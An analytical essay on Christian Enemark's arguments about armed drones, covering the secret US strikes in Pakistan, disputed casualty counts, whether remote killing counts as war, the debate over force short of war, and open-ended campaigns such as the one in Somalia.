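# Christian Enemark on armed drones, risk-free force and perpetual violence short of war

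## The secret drone strikes in Pakistan and Enemark's demand for an explanation

An armed drone is a reusable aircraft with no one on board that carries a weapon and the sensors to aim it. Since shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States has used armed drones to kill suspected terrorists and insurgents, mostly with crews on another continent, out of reach of anyone they fire at. Christian Enemark, a scholar of international relations, has argued since 2011 that the absence of danger to the crews weakens the restraints on state violence. A government that must risk its own people has a reason to hesitate. Without that reason, it may start using force more readily, and it may also go on using force for longer. These are separate claims, and either could be true without the other.

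Enemark is Professor of International Relations at the University of Southampton. He was at the Australian National University when he wrote about the Pakistan strikes in 2011, and later became a Reader at Aberystwyth University in Wales. Two of his four books deal with disease and biosecurity. The other two are *Armed Drones and the Ethics of War* (Routledge, published in 2013 with a 2014 imprint) and *Moralities of Drone Violence* (2023). From 2018 to 2023 he led DRONETHICS, a project on the ethics and governance of drone violence funded by the European Research Council, and in 2021 he edited the collection *Ethics of Drone Strikes*. His current project is about humanlike military robots, particularly when people are right or wrong to treat a machine in war as an assistant, a user of force or a victim.

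### How a strike worked

Enemark begins *Armed Drones and the Ethics of War* with the death of Baitullah Mehsud, the leader of the Pakistani Taliban, in August 2009. Mehsud was lying on the roof of his father-in-law's house in South Waziristan, with a drip in his arm, when two Hellfire missiles hit the building and killed him and eleven other people. The drone was hovering about two miles overhead. The people who decided to fire and pressed the button were reportedly at the headquarters of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), almost 7,000 miles away. This was the last of fifteen strikes aimed at Mehsud. It is unclear how many people, if any, the first fourteen killed.

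The operator of such a drone sat at a console with a keyboard, a joystick and three screens, for live video, technical data and a map. Commands travelled by satellite and could take several seconds to arrive, so a second crew near the runway abroad handled take-off and landing. The Predator, the earlier of the two main American models, carried daylight and infrared cameras, a radar and a laser that marked the target for the missile. It could fly for 24 hours at a stretch. Gregory (2016) points out in *Dirty dancing* that watching for longer took only a change of shift at the control station. The people who fired the missiles at Mehsud had therefore probably been watching the house for hours or days.

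Even the identity of the drone operator is in doubt. Enemark thought it was probably a CIA officer or a former serviceman working for the agency under contract. But C. Christine Fair, a political scientist at Georgetown University who works on Pakistan, writes in *Drones, spies, terrorists, and second-class citizenship in Pakistan* (2014) that Air Force officers launched the weapons in every strike, including those the CIA ran. Her essay reviews seven books and reports on the campaign.

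The CIA began with personality strikes, on named people on an approved list. These required a high level of certainty about who the target was, which analysts built up from imagery, telephone intercepts and informants. In 2008 the Bush administration added signature strikes, which long surveillance had made possible. These were strikes on people whose names the CIA did not know but whose behaviour matched set signs of a threat. Analysts looked for those signs in a person's "pattern of life", which they pieced together from aerial footage, phone and computer metadata, and recorded voices. *The enduring problem of 'grey' drone violence* (Enemark, 2021) lists some of the activities that American officials had mentioned in public, including transporting weapons, handling explosives and consorting with known militants. The last could cover many people in a district where militants lived among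 everyone else. Laleh Khalili, writing in MERIP in 2012, gives the example of men loading a truck with fertiliser, who might be making a bomb or farming.

### The campaign and its dead

Gregory dates the first drone strike in Pakistan to 18 June 2004. Its target, Nek Muhammad, had killed Pakistani soldiers and humiliated Pakistan's army, but he did not belong to al-Qaeda and had not attacked Americans. Fair, drawing on the journalist Mark Mazzetti, describes his death as sealing a bargain in which the CIA killed an enemy of the Pakistani state and Pakistan's military intelligence service opened a narrow part of the country's airspace to American drones. The service required the drones to stay within fixed zones over the Federally Administered Tribal Areas (FATA), the border region next to Afghanistan, and the whole programme to run as covert action, so that Washington could never acknowledge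 a strike. Pakistan would claim the kill or keep quiet. President Musharraf expected no trouble with this, remarking that "in Pakistan, things fall out of the sky all the time".

There were few strikes at first. Fair counts nine from 2004 to 2007, then 33 in 2008, 53 in 2009, 118 in 2010, 70 in 2011 and 48 in 2012. So most of the growth came under President Obama, though it began in Bush's last year. By May 2013 there had been at least 350 strikes, according to the International Crisis Group's *Drones Myths and Reality in Pakistan*. The pace then dropped. There were no strikes in 2014 until June, when a drone hit Uzbek militants after an attack on Karachi airport, according to *Drone Strikes in FATA*. By 2021 the signature strikes appeared to have stopped.

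Nobody has a reliable count of the dead. The best-known tallies come from the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank, the *Long War Journal*, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in London. All three relied largely on press reports. The International Crisis Group notes that the press relied on anonymous American and Pakistani officials, because the army and the militants kept independent researchers out of FATA. For 2010 alone, the Bureau recorded 128 strikes (ten more than Fair) and between 755 and 1,108 deaths, of which 89 to 197 were civilians. The civilian share could therefore be anywhere from 8 to 26 percent, depending on which ends of those ranges are paired. *The Great Drone Debate*, a defence of the strikes, cites a much wider range of rival estimates, from fifty civilians for every militant to a civilian share of 2.5 percent.

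Two sets of interviews with witnesses gave opposite impressions. The Associated Press sent reporters based in Waziristan to the sites of ten of the deadliest recent strikes, where they spoke to about 80 villagers. By the villagers' account, about 70 percent of the dead were combatants, or nearly 90 percent excluding one very deadly strike in March 2011. The law clinics of Stanford and New York University interviewed 69 people who had witnessed strikes or surveillance or lost relatives, and reported grave harm to civilians. Fair finds the clinics' method poor because the team did no interviews in FATA and a legal charity that campaigned against the strikes arranged most of the meetings. This criticism seems right. But the team also reported that its witnesses feared reprisals from the army, the intelligence services and the militants, and the Associated Press's villagers had as much cause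 for fear, so the villagers' answers are only somewhat better evidence than a newspaper tally.

### Three tests without enough evidence

Enemark approached this record through the just war tradition, a body of moral thought that goes back to early Christian writers and now underlies much of international law. It has two parts. *Jus ad bellum* covers when resorting to war is just, with principles such as just cause, right authority, proportionality and last resort. *Jus in bello* covers how war may be fought. Its main principles are discrimination, which permits attacks on combatants and forbids attacks on non-combatants, and proportionality, which here concerns the balance between the harm and the military gain of a particular attack.

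In *Drones over Pakistan*, Enemark (2011) required that the strikes serve a legitimate military objective, discriminate between combatants and non-combatants, and keep harm proportional to the expected military benefit. By applying these tests of conduct, he treated the strikes as acts of war, an assumption he later gave up.

American officials were confident that the strikes were effective. Leon Panetta, then head of the CIA, called the drones the "only game in town" in 2009, and supporters could point to dead commanders such as Mehsud. Another argument, which Enemark has since set out himself, was that a man who spends his days avoiding detection has less time to recruit, train and plan. Hudson, Owens and Flannes argued in 2011 that the faster pace of strikes had instead added to the violence and made it harder for the United States to leave Afghanistan. In 2013 the journalist Jonathan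 Landay reported on American intelligence records covering the twelve months to September 2011. Of up to 482 people the CIA killed in that period, as many as 265 were not senior al-Qaeda leaders but people whom analysts had "assessed" to be Afghan, Pakistani or unknown extremists. Press accounts put the number of top al-Qaeda leaders killed in those months at six. Outside readers could not have known these figures when Enemark's article came out, just after the period ended.

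Signature strikes make the first test harder still. Fair asks how the CIA can judge what a killing achieved if it does not know whom it has killed. Signature strikes are also the main difficulty for the second test. The March 2011 strike at Datta Khel in North Waziristan killed dozens of men at a tribal meeting. Some American officials privately thought it a blunder, while others maintained that the meeting was a gathering of senior militants. The Stanford and New York team presumed that all the dead were civilians. Settling whether the attack was discriminate would require knowing who the men were and what the CIA had seen and believed before it fired, which only the CIA could disclose.

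The test of proportionality weighs expected military benefit against harm to non-combatants. An outsider in 2011 could estimate neither, so both doubts also apply to this test.

Enemark called the picture "murky" and judged it too poor a basis for deciding whether the strikes were just. He objected to the doubt itself, which he thought arguably damaged international norms on the use of force and the standing of the United States as a champion of those norms. He therefore argued that Washington should stop the strikes or explain publicly how they met the three requirements. If someone could establish that civilian casualties were low, that would begin the explanation he was asking for rather than count against his demand. His claim about norms is easier to challenge, because it depends on how other governments respond to the American example, which no record of strikes in one country can show.

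### Why secrecy was expensive

The article's subtitle is *Secrecy, Ethics and Counterinsurgency*, and Washington has a selfish reason to listen because of the last of these. Counterinsurgency is the attempt to defeat a rebellion by winning or compelling the support of the population around it, so what people believe about a strike can matter as much as the strike. In 2009 Andrew Exum, David Kilcullen and two colleagues, writing for a Washington think tank close to the American military, argued that drone strikes alienated Pakistanis from their own government and from the Western coalition. Kilcullen, who had advised General Petraeus, added the next year that drones can't hold ground, and that whoever holds the ground after a fight controls the account of what happened.

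Secrecy made this worse. Fair reports that American diplomats were frustrated at having to sit by while critics said on Pakistani television, several nights a week, that a strike had killed children. They could not offer contrary evidence because they could not admit that there had been a strike. The United States also could not apologise or pay compensation, though it routinely did so for civilians its forces killed in Iraq and Afghanistan. Khalili objects in MERIP that the counterinsurgency experts cared about how the deaths were portrayed and hardly at all about the dead. That is a fair description of what they wrote, and it means that they would support openness only where it served the campaign better than silence.

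### The case for the strikes and for silence

Government lawyers defended the strikes as lawful and precise. Harold Koh, legal adviser to the State Department, said in March 2010 that a state in an armed conflict or acting in legitimate self-defence need not give its targets legal process before killing them, and that American procedures for choosing targets were "extremely robust". Nobody outside the government could check those procedures, so Koh's assurance did not provide the explanation Enemark demands.

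Fair makes a stronger case by comparing the strikes with the alternatives. A colonial law of 1901 applied in FATA instead of Pakistan's constitution, and it allowed the state to punish a whole tribe for one member's offence. There were no police, so arrest and trial were unrealistic. The remaining alternatives were ground raids by American special forces, offensives by the Pakistani army, or leaving the militants alone. By March 2013 fighting between the army and militants in FATA and the neighbouring province had left some 758,000 people displaced, and Fair holds the militants responsible for about 43,000 Pakistani deaths since 2001. She suggests from these figures that the drones may have saved more Pakistani lives than American ones. She also disputes the common picture of Pakistani opinion. Most Pakistanis who had a view disliked the strikes, but polls found sizeable minorities in favour,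 newspapers printed columns defending them, and leaked American cables showed that many politicians were indifferent or privately supportive.

Fair's account of the secrecy is more awkward for Enemark than her defence of the strikes. Pakistan had insisted on secrecy from the start, and Fair expected its army to end the programme if it ceased to be covert. In that case Enemark's two options are nearly the same, because if Washington explained the strikes fully in public, it would lose access to the airspace and the strikes would stop anyway. Yet Fair does not defend the secrecy. She thinks it served Pakistan's generals, who got their enemies killed and took neither credit nor blame, while elected politicians protested and looked helpless. She also notes that the works under review, which disagree about much else, agree on the need for more transparency.

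American law defines covert action by the government's intention that its role will not be "apparent or acknowledged publicly", but by then everyone knew the drones were American. Kearns (2016), in *State secrecy, public assent, and representational practices of U.S. covert action*, examined the coverage of a 2014 strike in Pakistan, after which officials stayed silent and journalists had only rumours and debris. Kearns concludes that such silence does not win the public over, since it casts doubt on whatever justification is in circulation, but that it does turn attention to what happened and away from whether the killing was right. If so, persistent doubt does a more specific harm than the one Enemark named in 2011, because people keep arguing about the facts and never apply his three tests.

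### What Washington later disclosed

Officials were more open about the strikes for a few years. In May 2013 Obama defended the drone campaign in a speech at the National Defense University, and said that strikes would go ahead only with near-certainty that they would not kill or injure civilians. In July 2016 the Director of National Intelligence published casualty figures for the first time, reporting that 473 strikes from 2009 to 2015 had killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants. The figures covered strikes "outside areas of active hostilities", which included Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. By this count, non-combatants were between 2 and 5 percent of the dead, well below the Bureau's range for Pakistan in 2010.

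The gap is hard to interpret because the two sets of figures cover different places and years and, as Enemark remarks, it is uncertain whom the government counted as a combatant. The release gave one total for seven years, with no breakdown by country or strike, so no one could compare it with the independent records for a particular place such as Datta Khel. It partly answered the 2011 demand on discrimination, but it included nothing about what the strikes had achieved, which one must know to judge proportionality. Still, the disclosures count somewhat against Fair's prediction, because Pakistan did not close its airspace in response to the 2013 speech.

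Obama had ordered the government to publish such figures every year, but President Trump cancelled the requirement in March 2019. Trump's administration had also reportedly let military commanders and the CIA decide when to strike outside war zones. On 20 January 2021, President Biden's national security adviser ordered them to get White House permission first. Biden made this a standing policy in 2022, and Trump's second administration loosened the limits again early in 2025. None of these changes to who must approve a strike obliged the government to justify one to anyone outside it.

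Enemark was most interested in the vocabulary of the 2016 figures. The terms "combatant" and "non-combatant" apply only in war, but the US government used them for places where, by its own description, there were no active hostilities.

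## Whether killing without risk is war, law enforcement or force short of war

The choice between these labels affects who may be a target. In war, soldiers may kill enemy combatants whatever they are doing, and the rules permit some unintended civilian deaths. A police officer may kill only because of what someone is doing, and normally only to save a life. Enemark suspected in 2021 that American officials spoke of "combatants" to claim the wider permission to kill that applies in war, in places where they could not plausibly say they were at war.

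At home the same government had a reason to avoid the word "war". Its lawyers have long held that an operation is not "war for constitutional purposes" if it is limited in nature, scope and duration. *Over the Horizon Drone Strikes* (2023) explains that the low risk of American casualties helps officials use this doctrine to get around Congress.

In 2014 Enemark argued that the drone strikes outside war zones were neither war nor law enforcement, and that a proposed third category, force short of war, did not fit them either.

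### War as a contest

His case that they are not war has five steps:

1. War is by nature a contest. New weapons change how people fight, but violence that meets no contest at all is something other than war.
2. A contest requires some physical danger on both sides, though not equal danger.
3. The danger must be intrinsic to the act of killing, and the person who kills must face it.
4. A drone operator in the United States who fires at someone in Pakistan faces no such danger.
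5. The strike is therefore not an act of war.

The idea of war as a contest comes from the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, who compared war to two wrestlers, each trying to force the other to submit. He contrasted war with the action of a living power on an "inanimate mass". Enemark thinks a person under a drone is in much the same position as that mass.

The legal scholar Paul Kahn had drawn a stricter conclusion from NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, in which allied pilots flew too high for Serbian guns to reach them. Kahn argued that combatants may kill each other because each puts the other in danger, and that without this reciprocal risk there is no war. Enemark finds this too demanding because it would exclude a submariner who torpedoes a ship that cannot fire back, and a pilot who bombs from a great height. He counts both as fighting a war, because being deep underwater or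 high in the air is dangerous in itself. He acknowledges that terrorists enraged by drone strikes might attack American civilians, but he considers only the risk to people who kill or suffer in the strike itself.

Some scholars object that risk should be judged for armed forces as a whole, and the wrestlers in Clausewitz's analogy do represent armies. Enemark accepts that reading of Clausewitz, but replies that armies rarely face each other in the war on terror and that drone operators kill America's enemies one by one. This reply is weak for Pakistan because some of the militants in the border districts were fighting American troops in Afghanistan, so the two sides were in a contest even if the drone operator was not personally in danger. The reply is stronger where no American forces were fighting the target's organisation.

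Tony Coady, an Australian philosopher, objects instead that a target's inability to fight back does not free the attacker from the moral standards of war. Otherwise a state could escape those standards by making its own people safer. Enemark answered in 2014 that it was futile to apply the rules of war to something that was not war, but this only restates his conclusion. By 2021 he had a better answer, which started from the human right to life. Everyone is immune from attack until something removes that immunity, so a killing that is neither war nor law enforcement is presumably an unjust homicide. On this view, a state has fewer permissions to kill once its strikes no longer count as war.

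### Danger from the sea and the air

The submariner and the pilot are harder cases for Enemark. Before publishing his first book on drones, he defended a similar position against Sam Roggeveen, who saw remote control as one more step after high-altitude flight and long-range missiles. Enemark replied with cases in which people who fought from afar could still die. Cold War nuclear missile crews went home after their shifts, but an enemy strike could have killed them. Allied bomber crews had some of the highest casualty rates of the Second World War in Europe. Submarines can sink with everyone aboard, and two American Apache helicopters crashed during the Kosovo campaign. He suggested that even a "scintilla" of physical risk might separate warlike killing from other killing.

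The missile and bomber crews were in danger from an enemy, whereas the submarine and the helicopters were in danger only from water, machinery and human error. Only an enemy can be the other party to a contest, so the danger of drowning does not make a one-sided killing a contest.

Counting dangers that do not come from the enemy also gives odd results. In August 1998 the US Navy fired cruise missiles at a factory in Khartoum and a training camp in Afghanistan. Nobody at either place could hit the ships, but the sailors could have drowned, so by Enemark's test the attacks were war. They would not have been war if the Navy had fired the same missiles from land. And if the CIA moved its drone consoles onto a ship, the strikes on Waziristan would become acts of war, though nothing would change for the people being attacked. But Enemark cannot easily exclude these dangers. If only danger from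 the enemy counted, his view would match Kahn's, and much of the bombing of weaker opponents would no longer be war.

Enemark's reply to Roggeveen also included the moral idea that the licence to kill belongs to someone who is prepared to die in return, which does not follow from a definition of war. By 2023 Enemark was warning against mixing moral judgements with definitions of war. He criticises Jean Baudrillard's claim that the 1991 Gulf War "did not take place", and Avi Shlaim's description of an Israeli offensive in Gaza as a one-sided massacre and not a war, because both writers decide what to call the violence on the basis of a moral complaint about asymmetry. Enemark's own argument about drones is open to the same criticism.

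### Why the strikes are not law enforcement either

One-sided force is no embarrassment to the police. As Kahn points out, a criminal has no right to fight back, and nobody expects an executioner to run any risk. If the strikes were law enforcement, the operator's safety would not matter. Enemark gave three reasons in 2014 why they were not:

- A state has authority to enforce criminal law on its own territory. Outside it, that authority is much less clear, with rare exceptions such as international war crimes tribunals.
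- The United States was the victim of the terrorism in question, or expected to be, so it could not also be an impartial judge.
- Law enforcement aims at arrest and trial, and the police may kill a suspect only when they must do so to protect themselves or others. A drone strike has killing as its whole purpose.

The argument about purpose is the best of these. A judge with a grudge or a sheriff who crosses a border is still enforcing the law, though badly or without authority, and the same might be true of the United States.

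In 2023 Enemark described personality strikes as "administrative execution", a form of punishment in which officials condemn a named person without a court. Enemark had earlier treated the lack of a judge as one reason to think the strikes were not law enforcement, but now treated it as a reason to think they were an unjust form of law enforcement.

He opens the 2023 book with a case that is hard to classify, the American Reaper drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani and nine other people near Baghdad airport on 3 January 2020. President Trump said the strike would save American lives and "deliver American justice". The defence secretary, Mark Esper, acknowledged that he had not seen specific evidence of a threat to American embassies, and the attorney general, William Barr, called the question of imminence "something of a red herring". Agnès Callamard, then the United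 Nations investigator of unlawful killings, argued that human rights law applied and that the United States had arbitrarily violated Soleimani's right to life.

Signature strikes cannot be explained as punishment, because the CIA does not know whom it is killing. The American government suggested a separate category for them. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2010 that a state could use force in self-defence without being in an armed conflict. Philip Alston, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned that officials were blurring separate bodies of law. Enemark explains the danger that a state's right to defend itself would be treated as enough to justify a strike, and nobody would ask whether the state may kill that particular person.

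### Force short of war

Some philosophers also wanted a third category, but with stricter rules than the government's. The idea comes from Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) revived the just war tradition. Walzer was thinking of measures like the no-fly zones and limited strikes that contained Saddam Hussein in the 1990s. In the preface to the 2006 edition, he called it common sense that these were very different from actual warfare, even where international law classed them as acts of war. He proposed a *jus ad vim* (*vim* is Latin for "force") that would be more permissive than the ethics of war but not "overly tolerant". Thibault notes in *The Troublesome Ethics of Jus ad Vim* that Walzer never developed it.

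Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun proposed principles for limited force in 2013. They widened the list of just causes, so that a terrorist bombing, an attack on an embassy or the kidnapping of citizens could justify limited force even where it would not justify a war. Most of their other principles are restraints. A government must first try measures such as intelligence work, freezing terrorists' assets and cooperating with other states. It must judge that its attack is unlikely to lead to war, a principle they call the probability of escalation and regard as new. It must protect civilians more carefully than soldiers must in war, because it is answering a smaller wrong. They also lean towards requiring approval from the UN Security Council, with exceptions for hard cases.

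Under these rules, a state could use a drone to kill a man who was about to send a bomber to an embassy, if no police force could reach him, no bystanders were near and the strike was unlikely to start a war. It could not kill him just because he belonged to a hostile group and had come into view. Most signature strikes would probably break these rules, since an agency that does not know who someone is will struggle to show that he poses an imminent threat and cannot be arrested. Brunstetter later proposed a rule of "zero incidental civilian harm", which very few air campaigns could satisfy.

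Enemark objected in 2014 that Brunstetter and Braun define *vim* only by what it is not. They keep contrasting it with "full-scale" or "large-scale" war, so they are really distinguishing big wars from small ones. Size also depends on who is judging it, since a campaign that is small to the United States may be a war to the people of Waziristan. Enemark repeated the point in 2021, objecting that nobody had explained how a small or short war differs from force short of war. His worry about who judges is serious, because in practice the stronger side would choose the label. But a difference of degree can still be real. In international law, as Enemark notes, an armed conflict exists only where the fighting is organised and intense, and intensity is a matter of degree.

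Helen Frowe, a philosopher who works on the ethics of war, raises a separate objection in *On the Redundancy of Jus ad Vim* (2016). She argues that the ordinary principles of *jus ad bellum* already do everything the new ones are meant to do. A government that weighs the harm of an attack must include the risk of escalation, so a special rule about escalation adds nothing. Frowe points out that one may do more harm to prevent a genocide than to prevent the damming of a river, yet nobody infers that the two cases need separate principles of proportionality. She also rejects the idea that a weapon is more discriminate because it kills fewer bystanders, since discrimination means aiming only at combatants, which a soldier can also do with a crude weapon.

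Enemark and Frowe therefore reject the new category for incompatible reasons. Enemark thinks the moral rules depend on whether a strike is war. Frowe denies that killing is easier to justify in war, so the answer matters little to her. If she is right, the argument about wrestlers and submariners matters much less than Enemark supposes. In 2023 Enemark replied to philosophers who think the same morality governs killing in and out of war. He says it is easy to tell a mugger from a pedestrian, but in war each side claims to be in the right and outsiders can seldom settle which one is. That is a good reason to have separate rules for soldiers, but it does not show that danger to the killer should decide when those rules apply.

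Brunstetter (2016), in *Jus ad Vim*, replied that Frowe was arguing as a revisionist, someone who judges killing in war by individual rights and responsibilities and gives soldiers no special privileges. He started instead from how states and lawyers actually judge violence, and found that the rules were unclear for force that falls between policing and war. Frowe answered that none of her criticisms depended on revisionism, and that he was treating a gap in the law as a gap in morality. Frowe's argument is stronger. Officials' confusion about which rules apply is a reason to write clearer ones, and Brunstetter's might serve well, but it does not show that the underlying moral principles do not cover these cases.

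### A purpose for limited force

Brunstetter's 2021 book, *Just and Unjust Uses of Limited Force*, supplies some of what Enemark found missing, because it gives limited force a purpose of its own. According to Christian Nikolaus Braun's *But Is It Good Enough?* (2022), Brunstetter begins with how such force should end and expects only a "truncated victory", in which a district regains some order or a threat is contained, perhaps with the enemy still in place. He derives a presumption against escalation and a predisposition towards maximal restraint from these modest aims. He also requires leaders to make a "Rubicon assessment" of whether a case warrants a conventional war or something less.

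Limited force would then be force that aims to contain a threat or restore order, and war would be force that aims to defeat an enemy. This is a positive definition, but it does not cleanly separate the two. In 1991 an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait and then stopped, which was a limited aim, but the conflict was plainly a war. The Rubicon assessment also concerns how much force to use, so the distinction again depends partly on scale. Thibault, writing after the book, still thought the distinction rested almost entirely on the lesser degree of force, and cited Enemark's objection as unresolved.

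It is also unclear whom Brunstetter would allow a drone to kill. In a note to his 2016 reply, he described a standard for preventive strikes under which a state could kill members of a terrorist group much as it may kill enemy soldiers, subject to due process and strict limits on harm to bystanders. Finlay (2023), in the review *Daniel R Brunstetter*, says the book permits attacks only on people who pose an active threat. Thibault reads it as also permitting attacks on people who are guilty of some wrong or pose a looming threat. Finlay's reading would rule out killing a commander asleep at home, but Thibault's would probably allow it.

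Christian Nikolaus Braun reports that, apart from the charge of redundancy, critics have mostly worried that a third set of rules would make force easier to justify. *Is There a Right to Use Military Force*, an essay from 2024, doubts that the presumption against escalation can limit much, because Brunstetter leaves "escalation" undefined, and suggests that *jus ad vim* is mainly a right of the strong. The essay treats the strikes on Houthi positions in Yemen, meant to protect shipping in the Red Sea, as a plausible case of limited force. Israel's campaign in Gaza fits much less well, because Israel set out to destroy Hamas, which is hardly a truncated victory. Yet Hamas is not a state, and the conflict was unlike the one between Russia and Ukraine. The essay asks, with some irony, whether this calls for another category, a right to *great* force. It prefers one set of principles based on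 individual rights, which puts it closer to Frowe than to Enemark.

### Sharing someone else's danger

By 2023 Enemark had loosened his test for war. He still requires danger on both sides, and still counts the submariner and the high-flying pilot as in danger, but the drone operator's risk may now be vicarious. For this, people on the ground, such as friendly troops, allies or local civilians, must be at risk, and the operator must be able to share in their experience through sympathy. The strike must also serve to relieve an immediate danger to others.

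Under this revision, many strikes count as war again. A drone crew that protects troops under fire in Afghanistan or Iraq is at war wherever it is based. The same is true of the French Reaper crew that supported commandos under attack by men on motorbikes in Mali in late 2019. Strikes that protect civilians from an attack can also count, which would cover at least some of those the United States carried out in Libya in 2011. Operators of small drones near a front line already counted as being at war, since the enemy can reach them. In a war between major powers, long-range missiles might also reach the distant control stations.

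Enemark still excludes the killing of people who are far from any fighting and threaten nobody at that moment. Baitullah Mehsud, who was killed on a roof with a drip in his arm, is a clear example, and a great many of the others killed in Pakistan were probably in the same situation.

Sympathy may make an ambush unbearable for an operator to watch on a screen, but the operator cannot die in it. The new test therefore depends mostly on the relief of immediate danger, which a police marksman also provides when he shoots a gunman to save a hostage. Enemark can separate the two cases only by adding that war is a struggle between political communities, a criterion unrelated to risk.

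The test also excludes some attacks that almost anyone would call war. Suppose a drone crew in Nevada bombs a barracks far behind the front during a declared war, and the enemy cannot strike Nevada. If the soldiers inside pose no immediate danger to anyone, the attack is not war under this test, but it would be if a pilot on board an aircraft dropped the same bomb, because the aircraft might crash. Enemark could avoid this result by judging risk for armed forces as a whole, as his critics had suggested, and he already does so in part by counting danger to comrades. But then he would also have to accept that some of the strikes in Pakistan were acts of war.

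## Perpetual force and the transfer of risk to civilians

In the second half of his 2014 argument, Enemark turned from what to call the strikes to how long they were meant to continue. He reasoned that killing is wrong unless it is justified, and that in war the justification begins with a promise that the killing is temporary and will lead to a better peace. A government that intends to keep killing indefinitely can't make that promise.

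Enemark suspected that the American drone campaign was a perpetual use of force because it aimed to manage the risk of terrorism rather than defeat an enemy. A government trying to defeat an enemy can stop when the enemy surrenders or agrees to a settlement. But some risk of terrorism always remains, so a government managing that risk has no such stopping point, and its only sign of success is that no attack has happened recently. The British scholar Christopher Coker had already described the war on terror as an "endless process of risk management". Enemark objects to endless risk management only when it is violent, not when governments manage floods or epidemics.

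Enemark called such a campaign *vis perpetua*, or perpetual force, by analogy with perpetual motion. Friction makes perpetual motion impossible in practice, and it can stop force too, so the term describes what the user of force intends, not how long the force lasts. A campaign meant to run forever would be *vis perpetua* even if it collapsed within a year, while a thirty-year war fought in the hope of a settlement would not. Enemark asks only that an end be conceivable and that the government want it, not that it set a deadline.

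This test may be too easy to pass. Almost any president could say that he would like the strikes to end one day, or that they will end when the terrorists give up. For the test to rule anything out, officials would have to say what would lead them to stop, and plan for it.

One objection is that policing has no end either, since no society expects to abolish crime, and nobody thinks this makes the police unjust. Enemark accepts this, but replies that the police may use force indefinitely only because the limits on that force are so strict. On this view, a state may use force under more permissive rules only for a limited time, whereas the United States was claiming permissive rules indefinitely. This is a good reply, but it implies that force is not wrong merely because it is endless. Under this rule, the CIA could have kept drones over Waziristan for decades if it had fired only at people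 who were about to kill someone.

### An authorization with no end date

Congress passed the Authorization for Use of Military Force (AUMF) on 14 September 2001. It allows the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those he determines were behind the 11 September attacks or harboured those responsible. The AUMF has no expiry date, and Enemark pointed out that it also sets no geographical limits and lets the president decide who the enemy is. Vladeck observed in *Bonus 99 Justice Breyer and the AUMF* (2024) that presidents of both parties have invoked it against groups ever further removed from al-Qaeda, and that Congress has not changed the text.

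President Bush promised to "rid the world of evil doers", a goal that was impossible but would have given the war an end. In his May 2013 speech, Obama said that no president could promise the total defeat of terror. He also said that "this war, like all wars, must end", and that the effort to dismantle terrorist organisations must continue. Because Obama spoke of both ending and continuing, Enemark concluded that the potential for perpetual force remained. Read literally, though, Enemark's own test is one that Obama passes, since he could conceive of an end and said he wanted one. Goldsmith and a co-author point out in *Does Biden Really Want to End the Forever Wars?* (2021) that Obama soon expanded what he had criticised as "a perpetual war".

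The AUMF is still in force. Dixon (2026), in *It's Time to Repeal the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force*, argues that successive administrations have stretched it to wage worldwide war "without foreseeable end". The National Constitution Center's *Looking back authorizing military force after the 9/11 attacks* lists strikes on Islamic State (ISIS) sites in Nigeria among the AUMF's recent uses. But Goldsmith (2026), in *The 25th Anniversary of the 2001 AUMF*, thinks it matters much less than it did, because the United States has almost stopped detaining terrorists, some of the threats have weakened, presidents now rely on their own constitutional powers, and Congress has quietly approved the "forever war" by other means. If Goldsmith is right, repeal, the most obvious legal way to end the strikes, would not be enough on its own.

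### Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen

The strikes in Pakistan did stop, and Enemark places the periods of constant drone presence there between 2004 and 2017. This doesn't refute him, because force meant to be perpetual can still end. But it exposes a difficulty with the concept, because the length of a campaign can't prove that it was meant to be perpetual. The evidence has to come from aims and plans, and the US government kept most of those for Pakistan secret.

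Somalia looks more like what Enemark feared. According to Army Times' *US carried out nearly 50 strikes in Somalia so far this year* (2026), US Africa Command (AFRICOM) conducted 10 airstrikes there in 2024 and 124 in 2025. DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, reports at least 104 more by the start of December 2026. The highest annual total before 2025 was 63, in 2019. AFRICOM doesn't release details of the units and equipment used, so it is unclear how many of these strikes came from drones. In 2025 it also stopped giving casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments.

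AFRICOM's *U.S. Forces Conduct Strikes Targeting al-Shabaab* (2026) gives the aim as continuing to "degrade" the group's ability to threaten the United States, its forces and its citizens abroad. That aim is open-ended, because a military can degrade an enemy for as long as the enemy exists. However, the strikes accompany a ground war that the Somali government is trying to win, and a Somali victory could conceivably end them, even if it isn't close. In Dawan Media's *AFRICOM says increased Somalia strikes driven by pressure on militants* (2026), the American commander, General Michael Anderson, attributes the increase in strikes partly to the momentum of Somali forces, who had pushed the leaders of the local ISIS affiliate into confined areas of Puntland, in the north-east.

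It is hard to tell whether even the Puntland part of the campaign has ended. New America's *Half a Year Without a Strike on ISIS-Somalia?* notes that AFRICOM had declared no strike on the ISIS affiliate for six months, and asks whether AFRICOM's numbers can be trusted. Somali media reported American strikes in Puntland in early November 2026, which AFRICOM denied. DeCamp also cites a *Guardian* investigation into undeclared drone strikes by the United Arab Emirates, launched from a base it shares with the United States. According to the newspaper's sources, one strike killed two men collecting frankincense in the mountains on 10 November.

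The United States began a campaign against the Houthis in Yemen in March 2025, and President Trump called it off in early May, after Oman brokered a truce under which the Houthis would stop attacking American ships. Crewed warplanes did much of the bombing, so this was not mainly a drone campaign. But the United States had made a demand that the Houthis could meet, and it stopped bombing when they accepted. It has made no comparable demand of al-Shabaab.

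### Moving the danger onto civilians

Enemark also objected in 2014 that civilians bear the danger while the force continues. He applied to drones the term "risk-transfer militarism", which the sociologist Martin Shaw had coined for a way of fighting in which a state protects its own soldiers by methods it knows will put civilians in more danger than other methods would. A drone's pilot can work from another country, but the people who live near the target remain exposed. They may die because an informant lied, the equipment failed, or they were standing too close.

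To show how far from a strike people can be harmed, Enemark gave figures for the 500-pound Paveway II bomb, which the Reaper can carry. Its blast is lethal to half of those exposed within about 20 metres, and the recommended safe distance for unprotected troops is 500 metres. These figures are a poor guide to a typical strike in Pakistan, where the usual weapon was the Hellfire missile, which has a much smaller charge. Enemark has since noted that some Hellfires carry long blades instead of explosives. The safe distance also includes a wide margin, but an army allows its own troops that margin, while a family in the next house gets no warning to move away.

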